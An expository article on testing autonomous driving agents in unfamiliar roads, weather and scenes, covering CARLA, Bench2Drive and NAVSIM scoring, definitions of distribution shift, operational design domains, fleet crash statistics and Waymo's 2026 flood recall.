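# Testing autonomous driving agents on roads, weather and scenes they were not trained for

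## How driving agents are trained and scored

A driving agent is a learned or programmed system that turns sensor or map input into steering, braking and acceleration. The car it controls is called the ego vehicle. Research groups compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of routes or recorded scenes with a rule for scoring each drive numerically. Most benchmark scenes resemble the roads, weather and traffic in the agent's training data, so a high score doesn't show how well the agent would drive somewhere unfamiliar. Out-of-distribution testing is meant to measure this by deliberately changing the conditions, for instance by using a town absent from the training data, adding fog, or starting the car at an odd angle in its lane. How the agents learn and what the usual scores count determine what such tests can show.

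### Input, output and training

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the rules of a public competition for agents in the CARLA simulator, allows a typical set of sensors: up to eight cameras, two lidars (laser scanners that measure distance), four radars, a satellite positioning receiver, a motion sensor and a speedometer. The agent also receives a coarse route, whose points can be hundreds of metres apart, with an instruction at each point such as "turn left at the intersection". Early agents output values for steering, throttle and brake at every moment. Most newer ones output a trajectory, a series of planned positions for the next few seconds, which a conventional controller follows by steering, accelerating and braking. An end-to-end agent uses one neural network to turn sensor data into a plan, while a modular agent has separate parts for perception, planning and control.

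Most agents learn by imitation. In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) recorded human drivers in a simulated town and trained a network to predict the driver's action from the camera image and the current instruction. Recording human drivers is expensive, so most groups now train the agent to copy a program. This program is called a privileged agent because the simulator gives it the true positions of objects instead of camera or lidar data. The most common one in CARLA, PDM-Lite, searches the lane map for a route, predicts collisions from the true outlines and speeds of other road users, and follows rules for when to brake. The student agent learns to reproduce the program's actions from its own sensors.

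A program that drives well does not necessarily produce good demonstrations for a student to learn from. PDM-Lite brakes for pedestrians outside the student's camera view, and the student cannot learn to react to something missing from its input. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) hid such objects from the expert and made it slow down at night and in heavy rain. The expert's own scores hardly changed, but training the same student network on the new demonstrations raised its score from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on Longest6 v2, a set of routes about two kilometres long.

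In reinforcement learning, the agent drives without demonstrations to copy, receives a reward computed from the result, and adjusts its network so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a reward that rose with speed and progress towards the goal, and fell with collision damage and the car's overlap with the pavement or the opposite lane. Their reinforcement-learning agent drove worse than the one they trained by imitation. The method needs very long stretches of simulated driving, which take a lot of computation when the simulator has to draw every camera image. Think2Drive, one of the stronger agents trained this way in CARLA, is a privileged agent.

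### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Suppose a human driver records a drive down a straight street, and an agent plans the next two seconds of driving from one of the recorded images. The plan drifts steadily sideways and ends half a metre from the recorded path.

An open-loop test compares the agent's planned path with the path the human driver took in the recording. If the two are 12.5, 25, 37.5 and 50 centimetres apart at successive half-second steps, the average distance, called the L2 error, is about 31 centimetres. The agent then receives the next recorded image, taken when the human driver was in the middle of the lane, so the agent's drift does not carry over.

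In a closed-loop test, the car follows the agent's plan, so if it ends up half a metre to the side, the next image shows the street from that position. If the agent repeats the error instead of steering back, the car is a metre off, and an ordinary car in a lane 3.5 metres wide then has two wheels over the line. An agent that steers back and one that repeats the error have the same L2 error, so a low L2 error does not guarantee good driving.

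### The main test beds

**CARLA** is an open-source simulator with towns that artists laid out and furnished by hand. At every step it moves the ego vehicle as the agent commands, lets the other traffic respond, and renders new sensor data. The 2017 release had one town for training and one for testing, and its developers also kept two of the six weather conditions out of training. CARLA now has twelve towns, and whether the training and test towns are separate depends on the benchmark. Longest6 v2 uses towns that agents may have trained in. On the Town13 validation benchmark, which has 20 routes averaging 12.4 kilometres, agents may not train on data from the test town.

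**Bench2Drive** (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) runs in CARLA and has become the usual closed-loop test for end-to-end agents. It covers 44 traffic situations, such as a car cutting in or roadworks blocking the lane. Each situation has five routes of about 150 metres, making 220 in all, in varied weather. The agent receives camera, lidar and radar data. The official training set has 10,000 clips from the same twelve towns and 44 situations as the test routes, so little in a test route differs in kind from the training data.

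**nuPlan** uses recordings of real city traffic instead of an artist-made town. The agent receives a map and a box for each surrounding road user but no camera view, so nuPlan tests only planning. In closed-loop mode, the agent's vehicle follows the agent's plan, while other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow a simple rule-based driver model. The recordings are split into training, validation and test sets.

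**NAVSIM** uses about 120 hours of nuPlan driving and supplies the real camera images. The agent receives the images up to one moment and returns a single plan for the next four seconds. A simulated car then follows the plan while all other road users follow their recorded paths (*MORE*, 2026). The car can hit something or leave the road, but the agent receives no images from the car's new positions and never revises the plan. NAVSIM's second version partly addresses this by having the agent plan once more, using views rendered in advance around the place the human driver had reached four seconds later. NAVSIM's main test set, navtest, has 12,146 scenes, and the harder two-stage set, navhard, has 450 (*SV-WAM*, 2026). NAVSIM keeps its test recordings out of training, but Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *LaWanle* that every state it tests lies on or near the human driver's path.

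### CARLA's Driving Score and Success Rate

The Driving Score of a route is the percentage of the route that the agent completes, multiplied by a penalty between 0 and 1 for its infractions. A benchmark reports the mean over its routes. Two versions of the penalty are in circulation. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* every infraction multiplies the score by a factor below one. Version 2.1, in force since March 2025, adds up coefficients instead:

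penalty = 1 / (1 + sum of the coefficients of all infractions)

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Under the current rules, an agent that completes 90% of a route, runs one red light and hits one car gets a penalty of 1 / (1 + 0.40 + 0.70), or 0.476, and a Driving Score of 42.9. Under the older rules, the penalty is 0.70 × 0.60, or 0.42, and the score is 37.8. The two versions give nearly the same result for a single infraction but differ more as infractions accumulate. The older version still matters because the published Bench2Drive and Longest6 v2 results use it.

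Multiplying the penalties makes the Driving Score depend heavily on route length. Each red light an agent runs multiplies its score by 0.70, so an agent that runs one per kilometre and otherwise drives perfectly scores 1.4 out of 100 on a 12-kilometre route. On 150-metre routes, the same driving averages 95.5, because the agent finishes about 85% of them without an infraction and scores 70 on the rest. The agent can also raise its score on the long route by stopping early. If it parks after three kilometres, having completed a quarter of the route and run three red lights, it scores 8.6, six times its score for finishing. CARLA's organisers changed the formula because competitors had discovered this. Under the new formula, which sums the coefficients, the same agent scores 11.4 for parking and 17.2 for finishing.

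Researchers often report results on long routes with a Normalised Driving Score, whose penalty accounts for the distance driven. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) uses this score for the 12-kilometre routes. Jia and colleagues chose short routes for much the same reason. In their example, an agent covers 90% of a route in three otherwise identical runs, running zero, one or two red lights. The runs score 90, 63 and 44.1, a spread that can obscure the difference between two agents.

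Bench2Drive also reports a Success Rate, the share of routes that the agent finishes in time and without any infraction. On short routes, this is stricter than the Driving Score. If the agent completes a route but runs one red light, it still gets a Driving Score of 70 out of 100, but the route counts as a failure in the Success Rate.

Part of a Bench2Drive score can come from the benchmark's own software. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that the default controller often discards the agent's steering and aims the car at the next point of the route. When they switched this off for two widely cited agents on a ten-route subset, UniAD's score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. A dummy agent that ignored all sensors and drove towards the route points at five metres per second scored 48.6 with the default controller. Ten routes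 is a small sample, but the five-point gap between UniAD and the dummy is reason enough to ask which controller was used for a published score.

### The nuPlan score, PDMS and EPDMS

The closed-loop nuPlan score multiplies checks that the plan must pass, such as causing no collision and staying on the road, by a weighted average of measures such as progress and comfort. A plan gets full credit for comfort if six quantities, including acceleration, jerk and the rate of turning, stay within limits fitted to human driving for the whole trajectory, and none otherwise.

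NAVSIM has the same structure. Its first score takes its name from a rule-based planner, the Predictive Driver Model, and is therefore the Predictive Driver Model Score:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

NC stands for no at-fault collision. DAC stands for drivable area compliance, which requires the whole car to stay on the road, so the score is zero if one corner crosses the kerb. EP is ego progress relative to what the rule-based planner could safely achieve, TTC checks that the car never comes within a short time of a collision, and C is comfort. A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress and passes everything else gets (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 91.7 on the usual 100-point scale.

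The extended version, EPDMS, came with NAVSIM's second version. *SimWAM* (2026) gives it as

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

The new terms are driving direction (DDC), traffic lights (TLC), lane keeping (LK), and two measures of comfort. HC measures how smoothly the plan continues the car's past motion, and EC measures consistency between successive plans. If the human driver failed a check in the same scene, the agent gets full marks on it. The navhard score is the score on the real images multiplied by a weighted average of the scores on the rendered follow-up views, with the most weight on views close to the end of the agent's own plan. An agent that scores 70 on the real images and 60 on the rendered views ends with about 42. Navhard scores look low beside navtest scores both because of this multiplication and because the scenes are harder.

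### Where leading agents stand

On Bench2Drive, the best published sensor-based agent scores within two points of its expert. The table compares it with PDM-Lite and a privileged agent that learned by imitation.

| Agent | Input | Driving Score | Success Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite (rule-based expert) | True object positions | 97.0 | 92.3 |
| TransFuser v6 | Cameras, lidar, radar | 95.2 | 86.8 |
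| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 92.4 | 83.8 |

Nguyen and colleagues trained TransFuser v6 on their revised demonstrations. It still fails about 29 of the 220 routes, compared with 17 for PDM-Lite. In October 2026, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues compared it with about fifteen other agents in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. It still ranked first, with a smaller version scoring 94.7, while the next best agents, SparseDriveV2 and AlignDrive, scored about 89. TransFuser v6's lead reflects its data as well as its design, because it was trained on its own larger dataset and the other two on the official Bench2Drive clips.

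The top agents on NAVSIM score just as close to the human driver. *FPD-Drive* (2026) reports a PDMS of 94.8 for the recorded human on navtest and 93.7 for an agent called DrivoR. The human loses points almost entirely on progress, scoring 87.5 to DrivoR's 90.0. A cautious driver who makes no mistakes can therefore score lower than one who makes more progress, so a score above the human's would not by itself mean safer driving.

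The human reference score is less certain for EPDMS. Gao and colleagues report 94.5 on navtest, compared with 91.7 for WA-JEPA, the best released agent they tested. *SimWAM* reports a human score of 90.3, which would put WA-JEPA ahead. However, applying the EPDMS formula to the component scores in the same *SimWAM* row gives about 94.4, so 94.5 is more credible.

Scores on navhard leave far more room for improvement. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' planning method raised a mid-sized agent's score from 31.9 to 38.0, and they note that higher scores have been reported for agents with much larger vision networks. A privileged planner, which Nguyen and colleagues give as the upper reference, reaches only 51.3.

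## What makes a driving condition out of distribution

An agent could score 38 on navhard because the scenes are unfamiliar to it, or only because they are difficult. Telling these causes apart requires a definition of "familiar."

### A distribution over driving situations

A distribution of driving conditions is every situation a car could meet, together with how often each one occurs. An agent's training data are a sample from one distribution, and the roads where someone tests or uses the agent have their own. A test is in-distribution if it has the same range and mix of conditions as the training data. Distribution shift is any difference between the two distributions.

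The mix of conditions in a test can change a score even when the range of conditions stays the same. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures 94% accuracy, while a tester with the numbers reversed measures 86%. Similarly, an agent that drives better by day than at night scores lower on a test with more night routes, even if it trained on both. Such a test differs from the training data in its mix, but no single route in it is out of distribution.

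### Why "never seen before" fails as a definition

Every scene a driving agent encounters is new to it, so novelty alone does not make a scene out of distribution. Even a second drive along the training route produces entirely new images, because two camera images taken a tenth of a second apart from a moving car differ in almost every pixel.

The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) notes that the literature has no clear definition and offers one based on probability density. An input x with its correct output y is out of distribution if

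p(x, y) < ε

where p is a density estimated from the training data and ε is a small threshold. A new image then counts as familiar if it lies close to many old ones. However, someone has to choose the threshold, and it is difficult to estimate a density over images with millions of pixel values. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, instead take disagreement among several networks trained on the same data as a sign of an unfamiliar scene.

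Similar images can also call for different driving. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) separates the distribution of pixels from the distribution of conditions people would describe, such as weather, road features and traffic. A child stepping off the kerb fifty metres ahead changes only a tiny part of the image but means the car has to brake, while a passing cloud changes the brightness of the whole image without affecting how the car should drive.

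A definition of "out of distribution" is useful for testing when it specifies which factor changed from the training data and how. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) describes each environment by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. It then counts how many factors differ from the training data. For an agent trained among cars on a rural road on dry summer days, the same road at night differs in one factor, and the same road at night with animals instead of cars differs in two.

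Naming the factors that differ from training also shows how much a test result can explain. In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026), an agent trained on urban streets, junctions and roundabouts has to drive at up to 90 km/h in map regions absent from its training data. The paper lists other changes at that speed, including longer braking distances and different steering sensitivity. The agent's view still reaches only 96 metres ahead, and an oncoming car at the same speed closes that distance in under two seconds. Because several factors change together, a failure would show that the agent cannot handle fast roads, but not which change was responsible.

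### Four kinds of shift

The survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) describes a domain as a distribution over inputs together with a function that gives the correct output for each input. For a driving agent, with x as the input and y as the right action, this corresponds to the two factors in

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

The distribution of inputs, P(x), changes if the scene looks different or the roads and traffic are different. The distribution of correct actions for a given input, P(y | x), changes if the same input calls for a different action. In a closed loop, the agent can also change its own inputs by driving badly.

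A change in a scene's appearance does not change the correct driving action. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The lane has the same shape, but the image's contrast and brightness are different. Statisticians call this a covariate shift, in which P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same.

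A change in road layout or traffic mix can affect even an agent that has no camera. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) took planners trained on nuPlan's recordings from North America and Singapore and tested them on recordings from four German cities and San Francisco. The new scenes included pedestrian areas and car parks, far more pedestrians and cyclists, and local driving habits. *Forecasting the Past* (2026), which is about predicting how other vehicles move, tests unfamiliar behaviour separately from unfamiliar surroundings. One test uses unseen cities and snow, and another uses manoeuvres removed from the training data.

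A driving condition can be out of distribution because the traffic rules differ, even when the scene looks the same. In most of the United States a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City the turn is illegal unless a sign permits it. An agent trained elsewhere would make the turn, and nothing in the camera image would distinguish the two places. Training it on more images from elsewhere would not help, because it needs information about which rule applies.

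An agent can also reach unfamiliar positions through its own errors, for instance by drifting to the edge of a lane where the human demonstrators always kept to the middle. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five parts of the interaction that can change: the starting state, the observation, the execution of actions, the way the world responds, and the reward. When an agent drifts by itself, all five are the same as in training, but the training data don't cover the states it reaches. Canevaro and colleagues provoke such states by adding random noise to the acceleration and steering commands, so their test combines a change in the execution of actions with the unfamiliar positions that result.

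### Novel, rare, hard and adversarial

A driving condition is novel if it differs from the training data in a named factor, such as time of day. For an agent trained only by day, an empty, straight road at night is novel, even though night is common, the drive is easy, and nobody designed it to make the agent fail.

A driving condition is rare if it seldom occurs on the road. A horse-drawn carriage is rare in most cities, but a developer can make it familiar to the agent by adding hundreds of clips of one to the training data, and following one down an empty street is easy. In practice, rare things are often unfamiliar too, because ordinary recordings contain few of them. The density definition doesn't separate rarity from unfamiliarity, since a handful of examples may leave p(x, y) below the threshold.

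A situation is hard if it demands a lot even of a driver who has practised it. Turning across dense oncoming traffic is hard, although it is common in large cities and a training set can contain thousands of examples. An agent that fails at this turn may need to judge gaps better, but the failure is not evidence that it generalises badly.

An adversarial scene is one that a person or a search program designed or selected to make the agent fail. Suppose a program tries many versions of an ordinary cut-in, in which another car moves into the lane ahead of the agent, and varies the gap between them. All the gaps are common in the training data, and the program keeps one at which the agent brakes too late, although most drivers would cope easily. That scene is adversarial without being novel, rare or hard. Because the program searches for failures, the share of failures it finds does not estimate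 how often the agent would fail in ordinary traffic. Many adversarial scenes are also novel, such as the wall printed with a picture of a road in *Fail2Drive*, a benchmark by Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026).

### Borderline cases

Suppose pedestrians crossed the road at a certain spot in training, and in the test a zebra walks across instead. The agent should still brake, so the main change is in appearance. A detector that has to name the object also faces a category missing from its training data. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) gives kangaroos as an example. Researchers who work on detection usually call a new category a semantic shift, whereas Canevaro and colleagues use that term for new layouts and traffic. A zebra may also bolt, which would change the behaviour too, so a clean test gives it the pedestrian's path and speed. For a planner that receives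 boxes instead of images, only the size and label of the box would change.

A construction site without a warning sign is out of distribution if every site in the training data had one, even though it contains nothing new. The barriers still block the lane, so the agent should still go around them. If it drives into them, it has probably learned the shortcut of reacting to the sign instead of the barriers. The test would be harder to interpret if the sign also set a speed limit, because removing it would change the correct speed.

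A driving condition can be out of distribution even if the agent has met each part of it in training. Suppose the training data show town A in sunshine and town B in snow, and the test is town A in snow. A distribution over situations covers combinations, and P(town A, snow) is zero in the training data even though P(town A) and P(snow) are not, so the test is out of distribution. A count of unfamiliar values would miss this, because the town and the weather are each familiar. The factor to name is therefore the combination of town and weather.

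A new combination of familiar conditions does not necessarily make an agent drive worse. Mallak and Maalouf trained one agent among cars on rural roads by day, rural roads at night and urban roads by day, and then tested it among animals. It completed 86.8% of its drives on urban roads at night, a combination it had not met in training, compared with 87.5% on urban roads by day and 85.7% on rural roads at night, where only the animals were new. Mallak and Maalouf count urban roads at night with animals as a single change because the agent had met urban roads and night separately, but this setting differs from each training environment in at least two ways.

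In their results for unfamiliar values, the effects of several changes don't simply add up. Averaged over agents, moving from rural to urban roads and moving from day to night each cut success by 31% relative to familiar conditions, while both changes together cut it by 29%. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night together cut it by 81%. This last figure is less reliable because the only spring-trained agent they describe is a small network without pretrained image features, and its weakness may account for part of the drop.

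A power cut that turns off the traffic lights at a junction changes the right action but barely changes the image. In much of the United States drivers must then treat the junction as an all-way stop, while in Germany they follow the priority signs. An agent that has learned to drive on whenever it detects no red light would cross at full speed. Strictly speaking, P(y | x) is unchanged, because the rule for dark lights already existed during training, but the agent has no examples in which an input so similar to familiar ones requires a different action. For testing, this case belongs with changes in the right response, because the agent must do more than recognise the junction to pass.

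A car can enter a familiar junction four degrees off line while the road, weather and traffic all match the training data. If the agent does not correct its heading, the car will be 0.7 metres to the side after ten metres. Whether this entry is out of distribution depends on the demonstrations. A human driver who always enters straight provides no examples of steering back, but a developer can make the entry in-distribution by adding such offsets to the training data. The offset can come from a tester changing the car's starting state, or from the agent's own driving with no change to the test conditions.

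### Agents pretrained on internet images

Many newer agents contain a network that other researchers had already trained on images or text from the internet. Those collections are too large for anyone to check fully, and they probably include many examples of snow, dark streets and zebras. Gerstenecker and colleagues consider it impractical to trace what a pretrained network has already seen. They therefore allow external pretraining and forbid only training on the benchmark's own routes, scenarios and objects.

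An image network can learn what many objects look like from pretraining on internet photographs, but those photographs do not come with driving commands such as braking. The agent still has to learn from driving data how to respond to what it sees. It therefore makes sense to define a shift relative to the driving data and to report the pretraining alongside it. Under this definition, a zebra is out of distribution for an agent that has never driven near one, even if its image network recognises zebras.

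Pretraining can still make such a shift much less damaging. Mallak and Maalouf trained the same type of small network either directly on camera images or on features from one of three pretrained networks, DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2, which they left unchanged. With three factors changed, the agents with pretrained features completed 85% to 90% of their drives, compared with 49% for the agent without them. BLIP-2 provided the best features, but its agent needed about 2.4 seconds per decision, which is far too slow for a moving car. Each drive also lasted less than seven seconds, which leaves little time for complicated decisions to arise.

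Gerstenecker and colleagues found no such advantage on a benchmark that also requires unfamiliar behaviour. SimLingo, which builds on a pretrained vision-language model, lost 23% of its combined score relative to familiar routes, while TransFuser++, which has no language model, lost 16.5%. TransFuser++ also has lidar, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, but it does show that a large pretrained model does not guarantee a small generalisation gap.

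### The operational design domain

A manufacturer states an operational design domain for its driving system, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to the law firm Sidley, the draft required manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, road characteristics, weather, lighting and traffic (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

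The international standard ISO 34503, which ISO (2023) published as a common way to describe such domains, sorts the conditions into three groups:

| Group | Definition | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Elements that do not move from their place | Zones; road type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface; junctions; bridges and other structures; temporary structures |
| Environmental conditions | Weather and other surrounding conditions | Temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light, data connection |
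| Dynamic elements | Movable objects and actors | Other road users; the ego vehicle |

Traffic lights count as scenery because they stay in place, even though their signals change. Categories like scenery give testers a list of factors to vary. They are less useful for finding unfamiliar combinations of those factors, unless the manufacturer also records which values occurred together in the training data.

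A condition can be outside the training data but inside the design domain, or the other way round. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs as an example. A car for the European market has to handle a rare European sign even if its training data contain too few pictures of the sign for the agent to learn it. A Chinese sign is outside the car's design domain. Conversely, a company may record thousands of drives in snow and still exclude snow from the design domain because the car does not drive safely enough in it.

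The domain also doesn't specify how often each condition occurs. If it includes rain and night, a test could have 1% rainy nights or 50%, and the same car can score very differently on the two. Wiesbrock proposes adding probabilities to the description of the domain, so that testers can draw cases in the proportions expected in use.

Whether a condition lies inside the car's domain determines what counts as passing the test. Inside it, the car has to drive correctly, however unfamiliar the scene is to the agent. Real conditions may fall outside the domain, for instance when it snows in a city where the car is approved only for dry roads. ISO then calls for a fallback manoeuvre that keeps the car safe. A car that pulls over and stops in the snow has done what its manufacturer promised, even though it has not finished the route.

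## Why a good score on familiar conditions says little about unfamiliar ones

A manufacturer that includes rain, snow and night in its car's design domain promises that the car will drive correctly in all of them. A high benchmark score looks like support for that promise, but it usually comes from conditions close to the training data. The argument against relying on such a score has four premises:

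1. Most tests draw their conditions from the same range and mix as the training data.
2. A score from such a test estimates the agent's performance in that range and mix only.
3. An agent can score well there without the skill that people take the score to show.
4. Real use includes other conditions.

### The case for each premise

Bench2Drive and nuPlan test agents on drives that closely resemble their training data, so a good score on either is weak evidence of how an agent would handle unfamiliar conditions. CARLA's Town13 benchmark tests agents in a town they were not trained on, so this limitation doesn't apply to its scores, at least with respect to the town.

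A Success Rate is an average over a sample of routes, and it estimates the average only for routes of the same kind. TransFuser v6 succeeded on 86.8% of Bench2Drive's 220 routes. If those routes were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points, and testing on 22,000 routes would reduce it to less than half a point. But if none of the routes had snow, the larger test still wouldn't measure how the agent drives in snow.

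An agent can score well in familiar conditions without the general driving skill that would carry over to unfamiliar ones. A dummy agent that ignored its sensors got nearly half marks on the ten Bench2Drive routes it drove, and an agent that relies on a shortcut can score much higher. Suppose an agent has learned to stop at red lights by copying the car in front. On busy routes there is nearly always a car in front, so this agent scores about as well as one that looks at the light. On an empty road at night, it has no car to copy and runs the red light.

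The fourth premise is easiest to see when a company expands to a new city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) considers how an insurer should price coverage for robotaxis in a city where none have driven before. Past crash data come from a few places, such as Phoenix and San Francisco. Jang argues that the insurer can't treat a new city as another draw from the same distribution of risk, because its road geometry, pedestrian numbers and signal timing are different.

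### What follows from the premises

If the four premises are true, a score on familiar conditions cannot support a claim about unfamiliar ones. An agent that completes 98% of familiar drives might complete 98% of drives in snow, or only 10%. Claiming that the agent is safe in snow requires further evidence, such as a test in snow or a reason to believe that its skill carries over to snow.

An agent that scores well on familiar conditions may also drive well in snow, even if it never trained in snow. Mallak and Maalouf's agent coped well with the unfamiliar combination of urban roads and night, but they had to test it there to know this. A low score on familiar conditions is more informative than a high one, since an agent that fails on roads like those it trained on is unlikely to do better elsewhere.

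### How much the unfamiliar part matters

The cost of leaving out unfamiliar conditions depends on how often the agent meets them. Let w be the share of drives in real use that take place in unfamiliar conditions. The expected failure rate is then a mixture:

expected failure rate = (1 − w) × familiar failure rate + w × unfamiliar failure rate

Suppose an agent fails on 2% of familiar drives and 40% of unfamiliar ones.

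| Share of unfamiliar drives (w) | Expected failure rate | Share of all failures that happen in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | 17% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 51% |
| 20% | 9.6% | 83% |

At w = 5%, 950 of every 1,000 drives are in familiar conditions and 50 are in unfamiliar ones. The agent fails on 19 of the familiar drives and 20 of the unfamiliar ones, a true failure rate of 3.9%. A test on only familiar conditions would give a rate of 2%, about half the true rate, and would leave out the conditions in which about half of the failures occur.

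Such a test can also lead a developer to make the wrong improvements. Halving the familiar failure rate to 1% would halve failures on the benchmark but lower the expected failure rate in real use only from 3.9% to 2.95%. Halving the unfamiliar rate to 20% would lower the real-use rate slightly more, to 2.9%, without changing the benchmark score.

The 40% in this example is an assumption. If a developer knows only that w is 5% and the familiar failure rate is 2%, the expected failure rate could be anywhere from 1.9%, if the agent never fails in unfamiliar conditions, to 6.9%, if it always does. To narrow that range, the developer has to test the agent in unfamiliar conditions, for instance by generating them, and weight the result by how often they occur.

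The share of drives in unfamiliar conditions, w, is also uncertain and can change overnight. Snow might account for 1% of a city's drives over a year, but on the day it falls, nearly every drive is unfamiliar to an agent trained on dry roads. If all the cars in a fleet run the same agent, most of the fleet's snow failures for the year would happen within a few hours.

### The objection that a large fleet makes every condition familiar

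A company with thousands of cars on the road can reasonably reply that its fleet keeps encountering unfamiliar conditions and that its engineers can train the cars to handle them. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. When a storm floods an underpass or a road crew closes a lane, one of its cars soon comes across it and records it. Engineers can add the recording to the training data and the tests, and then update every car. Each car can therefore benefit from what happened to all the others, whereas a human driver learns mostly from personal experience. As the mileage grows, w should shrink until the remaining unfamiliar conditions are so rare that even a high failure rate in them adds little to the total.

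The company could also argue that it doesn't need separate tests if its fleet has a low crash rate. A benchmark leaves out unfamiliar conditions, but a fleet on public roads meets every condition as often as it occurs there, so its crash rate already includes crashes in unfamiliar conditions.

The strength of the objection depends on how much a clean record can prove about a rare condition, and on whether fleets learn to handle the conditions they meet.

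### What a record without failures can prove

Suppose an agent fails with probability p each time it meets a certain condition. The chance that it gets through n independent encounters without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an agent drives through 100 construction zones without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the agent would have to drive through about 3,000 zones without a mistake.

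The table applies the rule to a fleet that has driven 271.3 million miles and has never failed in the condition in question.

| How often a car meets the condition | Encounters so far | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 miles | 2,713 | 0.11% |
| Once in 10 million miles | 27 | 11% |
| Once in 100 million miles | About 3 | 63% |

(The approximation breaks down for three encounters, so the last row uses the exact equation.)

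A single condition met once in 10 million miles hardly matters, since even a failure rate of 11% would cause only one failure in about 90 million miles. But there may be very many such conditions. If there were a thousand, a car would meet one of them every 10,000 miles, and at 11% the fleet would have failed about 3,000 times by now, which the company would certainly have noticed. The company can therefore tell from the fleet's record that the average failure rate over all the rare conditions is low, but it cannot tell which of them the agent handles badly until a car fails there.

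The rule also assumes that every encounter tests the same agent. Jang points out that each software release can change the risk abruptly, so miles driven with last year's software are weaker evidence about this year's. The encounters are also not independent if several cars with the same software reach the same closed lane on the same night, because they are likely to make the same mistake.

Jang's results also give the objection some support. Using 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas, Jang found that a model that shares information between cities predicts crash counts much better than one that treats each city separately. An insurer can therefore learn something about a new city from experience in Phoenix. It is less clear which cities best predict which others. Jang estimates that researchers would need data from about twelve cities to detect whether giving more weight to similar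 cities improves the predictions.

### Waymo's recalls over flooded roads and construction zones

Waymo's recalls in 2026 show what happened when a fleet of this size met two fairly ordinary hazards. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A robotaxi recall usually means a software update or a new restriction on where the cars may drive. The vehicle total in the report includes every car with the affected software, which is far more than the number that malfunctioned.

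On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio (TTNews, *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*). The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its interim remedy, applied the same day, used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. In the mixture formula, this reduces w but leaves the failure rate in floods unchanged. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report. In May, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were still entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

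Two months before the San Antonio event, Waymo had presented a world model, a learned model that generates camera and lidar data for simulated drives. Waymo wanted it partly to simulate situations its cars had never encountered in nearly 200 million miles. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* lists a flooded residential area, a tornado and an elephant as examples. So Waymo did not expect mileage alone to make every condition familiar. It published no test results for the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the simulated floods helped.

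The car recognised the water and wrongly continued, so the flood is not a clear case of an agent failing because a scene was unfamiliar. The filing also describes the new restrictions as additional, which suggests that Waymo already had some rules for floods. Nobody outside the company knows how many floods its training data contained.

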